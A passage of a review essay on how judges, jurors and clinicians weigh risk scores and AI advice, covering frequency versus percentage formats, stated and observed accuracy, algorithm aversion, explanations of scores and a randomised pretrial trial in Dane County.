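When a report already states the final risk, readers have nothing left to calculate, but the risk may seem greater as a count than as a percentage. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found in 2000 that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than when they read that he had a 20 percent chance of being violent. The usual explanation is that the count, unlike the percentage, makes people picture violent patients.

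Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, in *Communicating violence risk*, tested this explanation by describing a patient's violence to 226 clinical psychologists in either vivid or plain language. If frequencies work by making people picture the outcome, vivid language should have the same effect. Vivid language made psychologists who worked in forensic settings less willing to release the patient. A vividly written file could therefore affect how a judge reads a frequency, even though the vividness adds no information about the risk.

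These studies used fairly small risks, where a reader can picture the few violent patients and forget the many others. The effect might be weaker at a risk of 54 percent, as in New York's high band, because the two groups are almost the same size. The wording would also determine which group the reader pictures. A judge may respond differently to "54 of every 100 people with this score had a new arrest" than to "46 of every 100 had no new arrest," although both describe the same result. Ruback and colleagues cite an experiment in which people voted for commitment more often when told that a man was 26 percent likely to be violent than when told that he was 74 percent likely not to be.

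A report could include both halves of the count, or both a count and a percentage. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* used percentages throughout but also gave one of them as a frequency to balance the impression, because people had perceived the two formats differently. For court reports, stating both halves of the count seems a sensible default, though none of these experiments tested it on judges.

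### Whether a different estimate changes the decision

The 155 former jurors made similar choices about the man's sentence and release in every format, even though their estimates of his risk differed. The crime may have been so serious that no format could have changed those choices.

*Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments* reports on a larger experiment with a national sample of 403 judges, each of whom read one of ten versions of a case. Some versions described the person's risk factors or how to manage the risk, and others predicted violence with a label, a percentage or a frequency. Predictions led to stricter rulings than the other kinds of information. Of the three prediction formats, judges thought labels had the most value as evidence, but this experiment also found no effect of format on rulings.

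The study had only about 40 judges per version, so it could have missed a modest difference, and fewer than one in five of the judges invited took part. But other characteristics, including the judges' legal philosophy and how much they feared letting a dangerous person go, did affect how restrictive their rulings were. This fits the possibility that judges follow high scores partly because they fear releasing the wrong person.

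Some people also set their threshold so low that a much smaller estimate wouldn't change their decision. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues surveyed 153 jurors from 14 real sex offender commitment hearings after the verdict (*How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*). To commit someone, jurors have to find that he is likely to reoffend, and 81.7 percent of those surveyed thought a 15 percent chance was enough.

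Jurors in real trials may not pay much attention to risk scores. For *Jurors report that risk measure scores matter in sexually violent predator trials*, Turner, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) asked 462 jurors from 40 trials what had influenced them. The jurors said the scores mattered, but less than other factors, such as the man's history of sexual offending and his failure to change. They may be wrong about what influenced them. They may also have counted some facts twice, since earlier sexual offences already raise a man's score on the Static-99R risk measure.

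*'He seems odd'* reviews other experiments and surveys with similar findings, and concludes that jurors in commitment cases generally give little weight to calculated risk estimates. If so, a high score in these trials does less harm than critics fear, though an accurate low score is also less useful. However, jurors in many of these studies got the estimate from an expert witness, so they may have discounted it because they disliked or distrusted the expert.

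The experiment in *'He seems odd'* used a written report instead of a witness. The 427 participants read about a man convicted of rape and estimated his risk, then read a Static-99R report and estimated it again. The report gave his score, the label "medium risk", and a five-year rate of 7.0 to 8.8 percent. The average estimate fell from about 48 to 26 percent, more than halfway to the reported rate. Participants gave the report more than "little weight", and the result shows that people can lower an estimate substantially when they have a specific figure.

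The report also reduced the influence of irrelevant facts. Half of the participants had read that the man was a sociable bank manager, and half that he was a janitor whom some neighbours called odd. Participants rated the janitor's risk 14 points higher before they saw the report but only about five points higher afterwards, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A judge's impression of a defendant can be misleading in the same way, so a risk figure may protect an unlikeable defendant.

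However, 63 percent of participants still gave an estimate above the reported rate. The main analysis also left out 171 people who had failed at least one attention check. Including them raised the average final estimate from 26 to 32 percent, so a percentage may help careful readers most. The reported risk was also fairly low, and the same method might not work as well for a man whose score really was high.

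### Stating the risk and stating the tool's error

The researchers mostly restated the risk and didn't tell participants how often the tool was wrong. The two kinds of information overlap, because if 31.2 percent of men with a score of 6 had a new arrest for a sexual offence, 68.8 percent did not. But readers have to do the subtraction themselves. They may take "31.2 percent" as an accurate measurement of one man's danger, and may not notice that the tool has also labelled many men "high risk" who will have no such arrest.

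A rearrest rate gives a judge a new estimate to move towards. A general statement of low accuracy, like the one Engel and Grgić-Hlača added to the Wisconsin cautions, gives her a reason to trust the score less but no better figure. The evidence that percentages lower people's estimates therefore supports replacing or supplementing the word "high" with a rate, but it doesn't show that judges would respond sensibly to an error rate.

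About six months after the Pennsylvania experiment, Ruback and colleagues presented the results to focus groups of officials in the four counties where they had run it. All four groups wanted sentencing reports to include the full breakdown of the score and worried that biased arrest records might distort it. The researchers suggested that reminding decision-makers of the tool's limits might be worthwhile, but they hadn't tested whether a reminder has any effect when decision-makers can also see the rearrest rate.

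## Being told that a system errs and seeing it err

A judge can learn about a risk tool's mistakes from an accuracy figure in a report, or by using the tool long enough to see some of its predictions fail. Researchers have compared these two sources mostly in low-stakes tasks, such as predicting the outcome of a date. A stated accuracy figure slightly changes how often people follow a system. Seeing the system fail can have a larger effect, and can make people reluctant to follow advice that is better than their own judgment.

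### What an accuracy figure adds

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk to read descriptions of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants predicted whether one dater had wanted to see the other again, then saw a statistical model's prediction and could switch to it. Some participants read that the model had predicted correctly for 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of an earlier set of daters, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so any difference in how often the groups followed the model came from what they had read about its accuracy.

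People who read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more often than people who read 60 or 70 percent. But people who read 60 percent did not follow it detectably less often than people who read no accuracy figure. This counts against using a low accuracy figure as a warning in court, because the report would otherwise give no figure. Participants may have already expected a program to be mediocre at predicting romance, in which case 60 percent would not have surprised them. The accuracy information that Engel and Grgić-Hlača added to the Wisconsin warning may have had little effect for the same reason.

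The four accuracy figures were genuine. Yin and colleagues built models that scored 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent on 500 other daters, then chose 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions. A tool's accuracy elsewhere can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases at hand, which is also the problem with relying on a national validation study to judge a tool used in Wisconsin.

Stating a low accuracy figure can even increase trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on detecting deception. People trusted a program more when they read any statement of its accuracy than when they read none, even if the stated accuracy was 50 percent, which is no better than chance. Perhaps any precise figure suggests that a program has been properly tested. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency,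 trust fell, and people who read the explained 50 percent trusted the program about as much as people who read no figure. But *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found no significant increase in trust from an accuracy statement combined with guidelines, so the effect may depend on the task or on what else people read.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, provide figures for the size of the effect. They gave 1,224 people the same dating task, with a stated accuracy of either 60 or 90 percent. In the groups whose model did badly in the first 20 cases, and before anyone had seen those results, the higher figure had these effects:

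| Measure | Increase when stated accuracy was 90% instead of 60% | Increase per point of stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the model after first disagreeing | 5.5 points | 0.18 points |
| Estimated chance that a prediction was right | 2.7 points | 0.09 points |

Someone who took the figures at face value would have changed her estimate by about 30 points rather than 2.7. Participants had a good reason to change theirs by less, because each prediction also came with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. Still, if judges responded like these participants, lowering a tool's stated accuracy from 90 to 60 percent would change only five or six of every hundred decisions where they first disagreed with the tool.

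### Jurors and fingerprint evidence

Like a judge who sees a high risk score, jurors who hear from a fingerprint examiner must decide how much weight to give a conclusion about the defendant reached by a method that is sometimes wrong. Professor Brandon Garrett, who has studied forensic testimony with several colleagues, thinks courts worry too much about how examiners phrase their conclusions and too little about error rates and proficiency. "Once the jury hears it is a match, they think it's a match," he told the University of Virginia School of Law. If he is right, the word "match" affects jurors in the way that "high risk" may affect judges.

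Jurors also bring beliefs about how reliable a method is. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, had 897 mock jurors read testimony about either a fingerprint comparison or a new technique for comparing voices. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with the fingerprint testimony. Hearing that a method has an error rate of one in a hundred should therefore lead a juror who thought fingerprint examiners never made mistakes to give a match less weight, but reassure a juror who already distrusted voice comparison.

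Information about error may have more influence when an expert presents it. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, ran a mock trial with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service and concluded that a defence expert can neutralize the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. They tested three rebuttals. In one, the expert explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints, much as the Wisconsin notice describes the general limits of COMPAS. In the other two, he had examined the print himself and testified either that it was unsuitable for comparison or that it did not come from the defendant. These two rebuttals gave jurors new evidence about the case, so the overall conclusion doesn't establish that explaining the general risk of error would be enough.

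People also seem to mix up how reliable evidence is with how much they mind each kind of mistake. *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2019), an earlier experiment with a nationally representative sample of American adults, found that people's aversion to different errors predicted how they assessed the evidence. In the decision model described earlier, someone who dreads a wrongful conviction should demand stronger proof before convicting, but the dread should not change how strong she thinks the proof is. If judges also mix up the two, a judge who dreads releasing a dangerous man may overestimate the accuracy of a tool that rates him high risk.

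### Confidence scores and hedged answers

An accuracy figure describes how often a system's predictions have been right overall, whereas a confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that one particular prediction is right. For risk tools, a confidence score can be the same as a risk estimate. If a tool predicts with 72 percent confidence that a man will reoffend, it has estimated his risk at 72 percent.

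Rechkemmer and Yin compared models whose confidence scores were between 50 and 80 percent with models whose scores were between 80 and 100 percent. In the groups whose model did badly, the higher scores raised people's estimates of the chance that a prediction was right by 7.2 points, more than the stated accuracy had. But the higher scores did not reliably make people follow the model more often, and they had no detectable effect on this after people had seen the results of the first 20 cases.

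Engel and Grgić-Hlača found a similar pattern with the Wisconsin warnings, which changed estimates of risk but not bail decisions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch to a model only when their belief in its prediction passes some threshold. They also suggest that anchoring may partly explain the change in belief, because participants saw a confidence score from 0 to 1 and then gave their own estimate on the same scale. If so, some participants may have repeated the score without being more convinced by it.

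Confidence scores may work better alone. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people trusted a model more in cases where its confidence was high. A safeguard needs trust to vary from case to case in this way. But Rechkemmer and Yin also cite work by Suresh and colleagues suggesting that people's ability to use such scores depends on their skill in maths and logic.

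In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked people medical questions and showed them a language model's answers. When an answer expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the model less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Neither study involved a risk score for a person, so neither shows how a judge would treat a caveat in a risk assessment written by a language model.

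### Watching a system make mistakes

Halfway through the dating task, Yin and colleagues told participants how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had each predicted correctly. The model had been right on 80 percent of them. After that, the stated accuracy explained just over 1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction, down from about 6 percent.

In a second experiment, 757 people read that the model was either 60 or 90 percent accurate. When the model then got only 55 percent of the first 20 cases right, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect. When it got all 20 right, people who had read 90 percent still followed it more often than people who had read 60. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50 and 90 percent, and this wider gap made a difference even after the model performed poorly. So people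 give a stated figure less weight once they have seen the model perform, but they don't discard it.

In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, once people had seen how the model performed, raising its observed accuracy from 55 to 95 percent increased switching by 0.75 standard deviations. Raising its stated accuracy from 60 to 90 percent increased switching by 0.19. As a rough comparison, observed accuracy had about three times the effect per percentage point.

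This is too much weight to give to 20 cases. A model that is right 80 percent of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer of 20 cases right, and so looking at most 70 percent accurate. The stated figure came from a much larger set of cases. Rechkemmer and Yin call relying on a short run of results potentially irrational. A judge who remembers three high-scoring defendants who stayed out of trouble has even less evidence of how accurate the scores are.

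Experience with a system can also turn people against it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer each time. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the studies meant their own.

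The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. In the airline task, people's average error was almost twice as large as the model's. But in all four studies that varied what participants had seen, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Most people who watched both the model and a human saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it work, although the difference was not statistically significant in one study. Seeing human forecasts go wrong had no comparable effect on people's willingness to choose the human.

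People who chose not to use the model generally earned less as a result. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. Letting people see the model err greatly reduced the weight they gave it, but it also made them worse at the task.

These participants had to accept or reject the model for a series of forecasts, or for a single forecast in the airline task, and could not adjust its forecasts. As Yin and colleagues note, a follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm when they could make small changes to its forecasts. Judges can always depart from a risk score, so they may be less inclined to reject a tool outright.

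Participants in Yin and colleagues' study also seemed to react more sensibly than those in Dietvorst and colleagues'. They tended to rely more on the model after learning that it had done better than they had, except when it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. Seeing a summary of both performances instead of one mistake after another may have helped. The exception suggests that a developer who exaggerates a tool's accuracy could lose users' trust when the tool falls short, even if it still predicts better than they do.

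### What a judge gets to see

Participants in these experiments learned about both kinds of mistake the model made, but a judge learns about only one. Suppose she detains everyone with a high score and releases everyone else. In the earlier example with a 30 percent false positive rate, the tool gives a high score to 390 of 1,000 defendants, 210 of whom would not have reoffended if released. She never finds out about those 210 mistakes, because the defendants are in jail. The mistakes she can see are the 120 people who reoffend among the 610 she releases.

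She can therefore observe only the mistakes in which the tool rated someone too low. She may conclude from these that the tool is too lenient and give high scores more weight, even though 54 percent of her high-scoring defendants would not have reoffended. Real judges release some people with high scores, so they can see a few false positives. But a person who stays out of trouble doesn't return to court, so the judge may not notice.

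A stated error rate had only a small effect in the experiments, but it gives a judge information she couldn't get from her own memory. Researchers can estimate how often a tool is wrong about high-scoring people by following those whom judges have released. That estimate needs care because judges don't choose whom to release at random.

### Rejecting the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues point out that accuracy figures address only part of the problem. Someone who learns how often a system has been right may still not know which of its recommendations to follow.

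Whether people can tell that a system errs depends partly on the kind of mistakes it makes. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, first had 305 people make predictions about 50 cases in one of three tasks, to learn which cases people find hard. The tasks were predicting reoffending from ProPublica's data, predicting the outcome of speed dates, and judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21. They then designed sets of machine advice that were equally accurate but contained mistakes on different cases. Some had mistakes on cases people usually got wrong, some on cases people usually got right, and some on random cases.

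Another 596 people used this advice. For the first 25 cases, they learned after each one whether they and the machine had been right. For the next 25, they got no feedback but earned or lost ten cents per answer. The table shows how often people accepted advice that contradicted their first answer, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model across all three tasks.

| Where the machine made mistakes | Accepted when the advice was right | Accepted when the advice was wrong |
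|---|---|---|
| Cases that people usually get wrong | 47% | 34% |
| Random cases | 37% | 21% |
| Cases that people usually get right | 36% | 12% |

Participants rejected most of the machine's bad advice when it made mistakes that few people would make, but when its mistakes resembled their own, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about a third of the time. They also thought that the machine with humanlike mistakes was more accurate than the one with unusual mistakes, although the two were equally accurate. So people's trust depended on the kind of mistakes they saw as well as the number.

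Risk tools probably belong nearer the top row of the table. In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants were right about 60 percent of defendants and the program about 68 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their predictions would have matched in about 54 percent of cases. They matched in 72 percent, so participants and the program must often have been wrong about the same defendants. This makes sense, because both used the same facts, such as age and criminal record. If a young man with several arrests never reoffends, the judge will still have seen him as dangerous and the tool will still have rated him high risk, and an accuracy figure would not alert her to the mistake.

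Teaching people that a system is fallible can also have opposite effects on different people. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and advice from an AI system. Some also completed a tutorial that showed them their own mistakes, explained the right answers and revealed that the system's advice could be wrong. People who had overestimated their own ability had been relying on the system too little, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. But people who had underestimated themselves became worse at deciding when to rely on it. *Knowing About Knowing* suggests that learning how well they had done made these people wrongly believe they were better than the system. On average, the tutorial did not significantly improve reliance or performance.

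Judges probably differ in the same way. A judge who trusts her instincts too much needs the opposite correction from one who defers to every score, but the Wisconsin notice gives both the same reasons to doubt the tool and no reason to doubt their own judgment.

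## Explanations of why a score is high

Unlike an accuracy figure, which is the same for every defendant, an explanation of why one defendant scored high gives a judge something specific to check, so it might help her notice that his score is wrong. In most experiments, though, explanations have either made no difference or made people more willing to accept wrong advice. The clearest exception comes from a task in which anyone who looked closely could see that an answer was wrong.

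### Three ways to explain one score

The 21-year-old in the earlier example scored 5 out of 6 on the PSA's scale for a new arrest. The simplest explanation lists the facts that added points to his score. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the result. The table gives both.

| Recorded fact | Points | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
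| Under 23 | 2 | 4 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 4 |
| Missed court date last year | 1 | 4 |

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, give the usual formula for finding a counterfactual. If *x* is the set of recorded facts and *f*(*x*) is the tool's result, the aim is to find altered facts *x′* that

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

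Here *y′* is the different result, and *d* measures the size of the change, for example by counting the facts altered. The PSA has only nine factors, so a computer can try every combination.

Points and counterfactuals can give different impressions of how much each factor matters. Being under 23 adds twice as many points as the missed court date, but removing either one would lower the man's score from 5 to 4, because he has seven points, the lowest total that converts to a 5. If he had eight points, he would also score 5, but removing the missed court date would not change his score. So a counterfactual partly reflects how close someone's total is to the cutoff between two scores.

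A third approach is to show the judge similar past cases, such as other men under 23 who had a charge pending, and what happened after their release. A handful of cases can mislead her. If 30 percent of such men are rearrested and she sees five chosen at random, there is about a one in six chance that none of the five was rearrested, and the same chance that three or more were. Showing her hundreds of cases would solve this, but she would then need them summarized as a rearrest rate.

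These explanations could help judges notice several kinds of mistake. If a prosecutor dropped the pending charge last week, the table shows that correcting the record would lower the score from 5 to 3. A judge who has already raised her estimate because of that charge can also avoid counting it twice. Similar cases might show that the tool treats a shoplifter and a burglar alike when their records match.

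An explanation could also reveal a factor that the law forbids. Loomis objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. A counterfactual could show how much his sex affected his score without disclosing the secret formula, since the developer could rerun the tool with only that answer changed. But a permitted factor that stands in for a forbidden one, as arrest records can for race, would be much harder to detect.

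None of these explanations shows how often the tool is wrong. Two men with the same recorded facts get the same score and the same explanation, even if police later arrest only one of them. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation would never change the decision of an ideal decision-maker who knew the facts of the case and the tool's recommendation, because it adds no new information. Real judges may still benefit if an explanation draws their attention to something they overlooked.

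### Eight judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Yacoby and colleagues tested counterfactuals on eight sitting judges from two American states. The judges averaged 16 years' experience and already used the PSA in their work. They read about defendants with charges and records from real Iowa cases, but with invented names and other personal details.

For each defendant, the judges saw the facts, the scores and a recommendation from A, the least restrictive, to F. They described their reasoning aloud as they decided. The researchers then showed them each single change to the record that would have made the recommendation more or less restrictive, and asked if they wanted to revise their decision. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

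At first, the judges almost always thought the changes were real. One saw a counterfactual in which a man had missed one court date instead of two, and asked whether that was now his record. Others couldn't understand how the changes could make the recommendation both stricter and more lenient. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was, though the PSA adds the same points for any pending charge.

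Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. Another said the counterfactuals would only make the original decision seem more clearly right.

After the first four judges didn't use the counterfactuals, Yacoby and colleagues wondered whether their instructions were the reason. They gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use a counterfactual. For instance, a judge who sees no real difference between a man of 22 and a man of 23 could check what the tool would recommend if the 22-year-old were 23. These judges could explain what the counterfactuals meant, but they didn't use them either.

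Only one judge described circumstances in which a counterfactual might matter. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive. But the judge's first thought was that the original recommendation might not be restrictive enough, so an explanation meant to encourage doubt about a tool could lead to a harsher decision. The judge also saw a use for counterfactuals at a hearing. If an old missed court date had raised the score, the judge could ask whether the defendant had been through treatment since.

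Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the confusion. Judges often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, for example whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. They don't normally ask what a formula would have produced for a defendant with a different past. Their explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of people without legal training.

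The judges may also have been right to ignore the counterfactuals, which contained no new information about the defendant. From the 21-year-old's counterfactual, a judge could learn at most that he only just scored a 5, so his risk is probably a little lower than that of most people with that score. She could learn this more directly from his total of seven points.

Eight judges are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Yacoby and colleagues tested only one way of presenting counterfactuals. They also acknowledge that the judges were used to working with the PSA without explanations, and that no real defendant's freedom was at stake. Judges may not accurately report what influences them, and they may want to play down an algorithm's role in their work. The misreading of counterfactuals is a serious concern even in such a small sample, because a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction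 for a real one could detain someone as a result.

A list of points might suit judges better. Several of the eight judges said they paid more attention to the facts behind the scores than to the scores. One objected to a score of 2 for a young man with no record, apparently without realising that his age alone could account for it, which a list would have shown. However, seeing the points made no significant difference to officials' estimates in Ruback and colleagues' experiment.

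### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI system in these experiments was much better at the task than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87 percent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood its reasons.

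To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, and for logic questions, it was a short argument for the answer.

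On beer reviews, people were 82 percent accurate alone and the AI was 84 percent accurate. People reached 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made the AI's answers more convincing whether they were right or wrong.

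Bansal and colleagues report in their summary that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, but their results for book reviews don't fit this. On that task, people who saw an explanation did about 5 percent better when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants learned to trust the AI less because most of its mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. People probably have fewer chances to spot a risk tool's mistakes, because these tools tend to be wrong about the same defendants as people are.

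Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that, when the AI's confidence was low, highlighted the strongest evidence for the alternative answer as well as for the AI's own. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt an answer may still be unable to work out the right one.

An ordinary list of PSA points contains only reasons for a higher score, since no fact earns negative points. The 21-year-old has no felony conviction, no violent conviction and no past sentence to incarceration. These facts would support a lower estimate, but the list omits them because they add no points. Including them might make a judge doubt his score more, but it would also make judges doubt the scores of other young men with similar records who do go on to reoffend.

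### Showing people how the model works

An explanation can also show how a tool combines facts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

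The critical test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot this mistake, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants read a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than people who didn't get the message, and among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

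That message was a warning, but unlike the Wisconsin notice, it was about the case at hand. It appeared only when something was unusual and told people what to consider. A court could use similar messages for defendants unlike those in the data used to build a tool. But such a message wouldn't appear for the 21-year-old, whose record is ordinary, even if he is one of the many people with high scores who are never arrested again.

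Showing people more of how a model works can also make them worse at judging ordinary cases. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula with eight factors made larger errors on typical apartments than the other groups that had a model. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. But the same problem could affect judges, since the PSA has nine factors and a judge has much more to read than a description of an apartment.

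### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

Professional training might help people recognise a bad explanation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

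Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without the AI, according to an AHRQ PSNet summary, and ordinary AI predictions improved their accuracy. For three of the patients, however, the researchers used deliberately biased models, one of which relied on irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians became much less accurate with these models, and that the explanations did not help them recover, even when the explanations highlighted the irrelevant signs.

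A judge might notice a forbidden factor more easily than a clinician notices an irrelevant one, because a judge would need no technical skill to see the problem with a list of points that included "male: 1 point". A clinician has to recognise what a highlighted part of an X-ray shows and then realise that it has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The clinicians' experience is a better guide to what might happen with complex tools, whose explanations are also hard to interpret.

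Other medical studies have had similar results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with an explanation too. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5 percent with the explanation was not statistically significant.

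In another of the eight studies, the 118 participants, none of them medical experts, understood counterfactual explanations better than two other kinds and were more satisfied with them. So counterfactuals may not always confuse people as they did Yacoby and colleagues' judges. But participants also trusted the AI more after counterfactual explanations, which helps only if its advice is reliable.

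### Making mistakes easier to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. They argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, and that an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

In five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line always went through a wall.

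The highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a maze that size.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied how easy the explanation was to use. When they replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong answers as without an explanation. When the line turned blue after going through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

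This theory could explain why Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit. Reading a beer review takes little effort, so highlighted words hardly save any, and checking an argument about a logic question may take as much effort as answering the question. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed this only after the results were known, and Bansal and colleagues did not vary the effort of checking. The theory also doesn't explain why explanations sometimes made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

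### Checking a prediction about the future

In the maze task, a wrong answer came with proof that it was wrong, but a judge who reads that a man is likely to be arrested again has no such proof, because nothing in his file can show that he won't be. Vasconcelos and colleagues list recidivism prediction and tasks with no correct answer among the settings where their findings may not apply. Their explanations were also perfectly accurate, unlike many that real systems produce.

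A judge can check whether the score rests on correct facts. Without an explanation, she would have to verify nine factors and work out the effect of any mistake. For the 21-year-old, the table shows that the judge should start with the pending charge. If the court's records show that the charge no longer exists, she has found a definite error. So explanations could make this kind of checking easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory requires.

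Some facts are correct but misleading. Suppose the man missed his court date because he was in hospital. The explanation might prompt the judge to ask why he missed it, and she could then reasonably give the missed date less weight. But the counterfactual score of 4 is only a rough guide to his risk, because it describes people who never missed a court date, and some people who miss one because of illness may also have unstable lives.

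Most false positives may involve no error for a judge to find. Suppose five of the 46 false positives among every 100 high scores in New York involved an error in the person's records. A judge who checked perfectly would catch those five but have no way to identify the other 41. The real number of errors could be higher or lower, but a tool with flawless records would still give high scores to many people who are never arrested again.

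Checking the facts behind a high score could even lead a judge to give it more weight. A judge who confirms that the 21-year-old has a pending charge, a conviction and a missed court date may feel surer that he is dangerous, especially if she had already noticed those facts in his file. But unless errors in the records are common, his chance of a new arrest is almost the same as it was before she checked.

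## How far judges and caseworkers follow scores in practice

Warnings are meant to keep judges from giving high scores too much weight, which assumes that judges would otherwise do so. Evidence from real courts only partly supports that assumption. American judges often depart from their tools' recommendations, and in several places they have given low scores too little weight for the tool to achieve its purpose. But in Virginia, people with high scores got longer sentences after the state introduced a tool meant only to shorten sentences.

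### A randomised trial in Dane County

The first trial to randomize whether judges saw a risk score in real cases took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the PSA. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked whether algorithmic recommendations help people make better decisions, a question they thought research on bias had overlooked.

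Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report results from 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. They were too strict with people who would not reoffend, and too lenient with people who would, about as often as judges who didn't see it. Neither difference was significant, whatever the defendant's sex or race.

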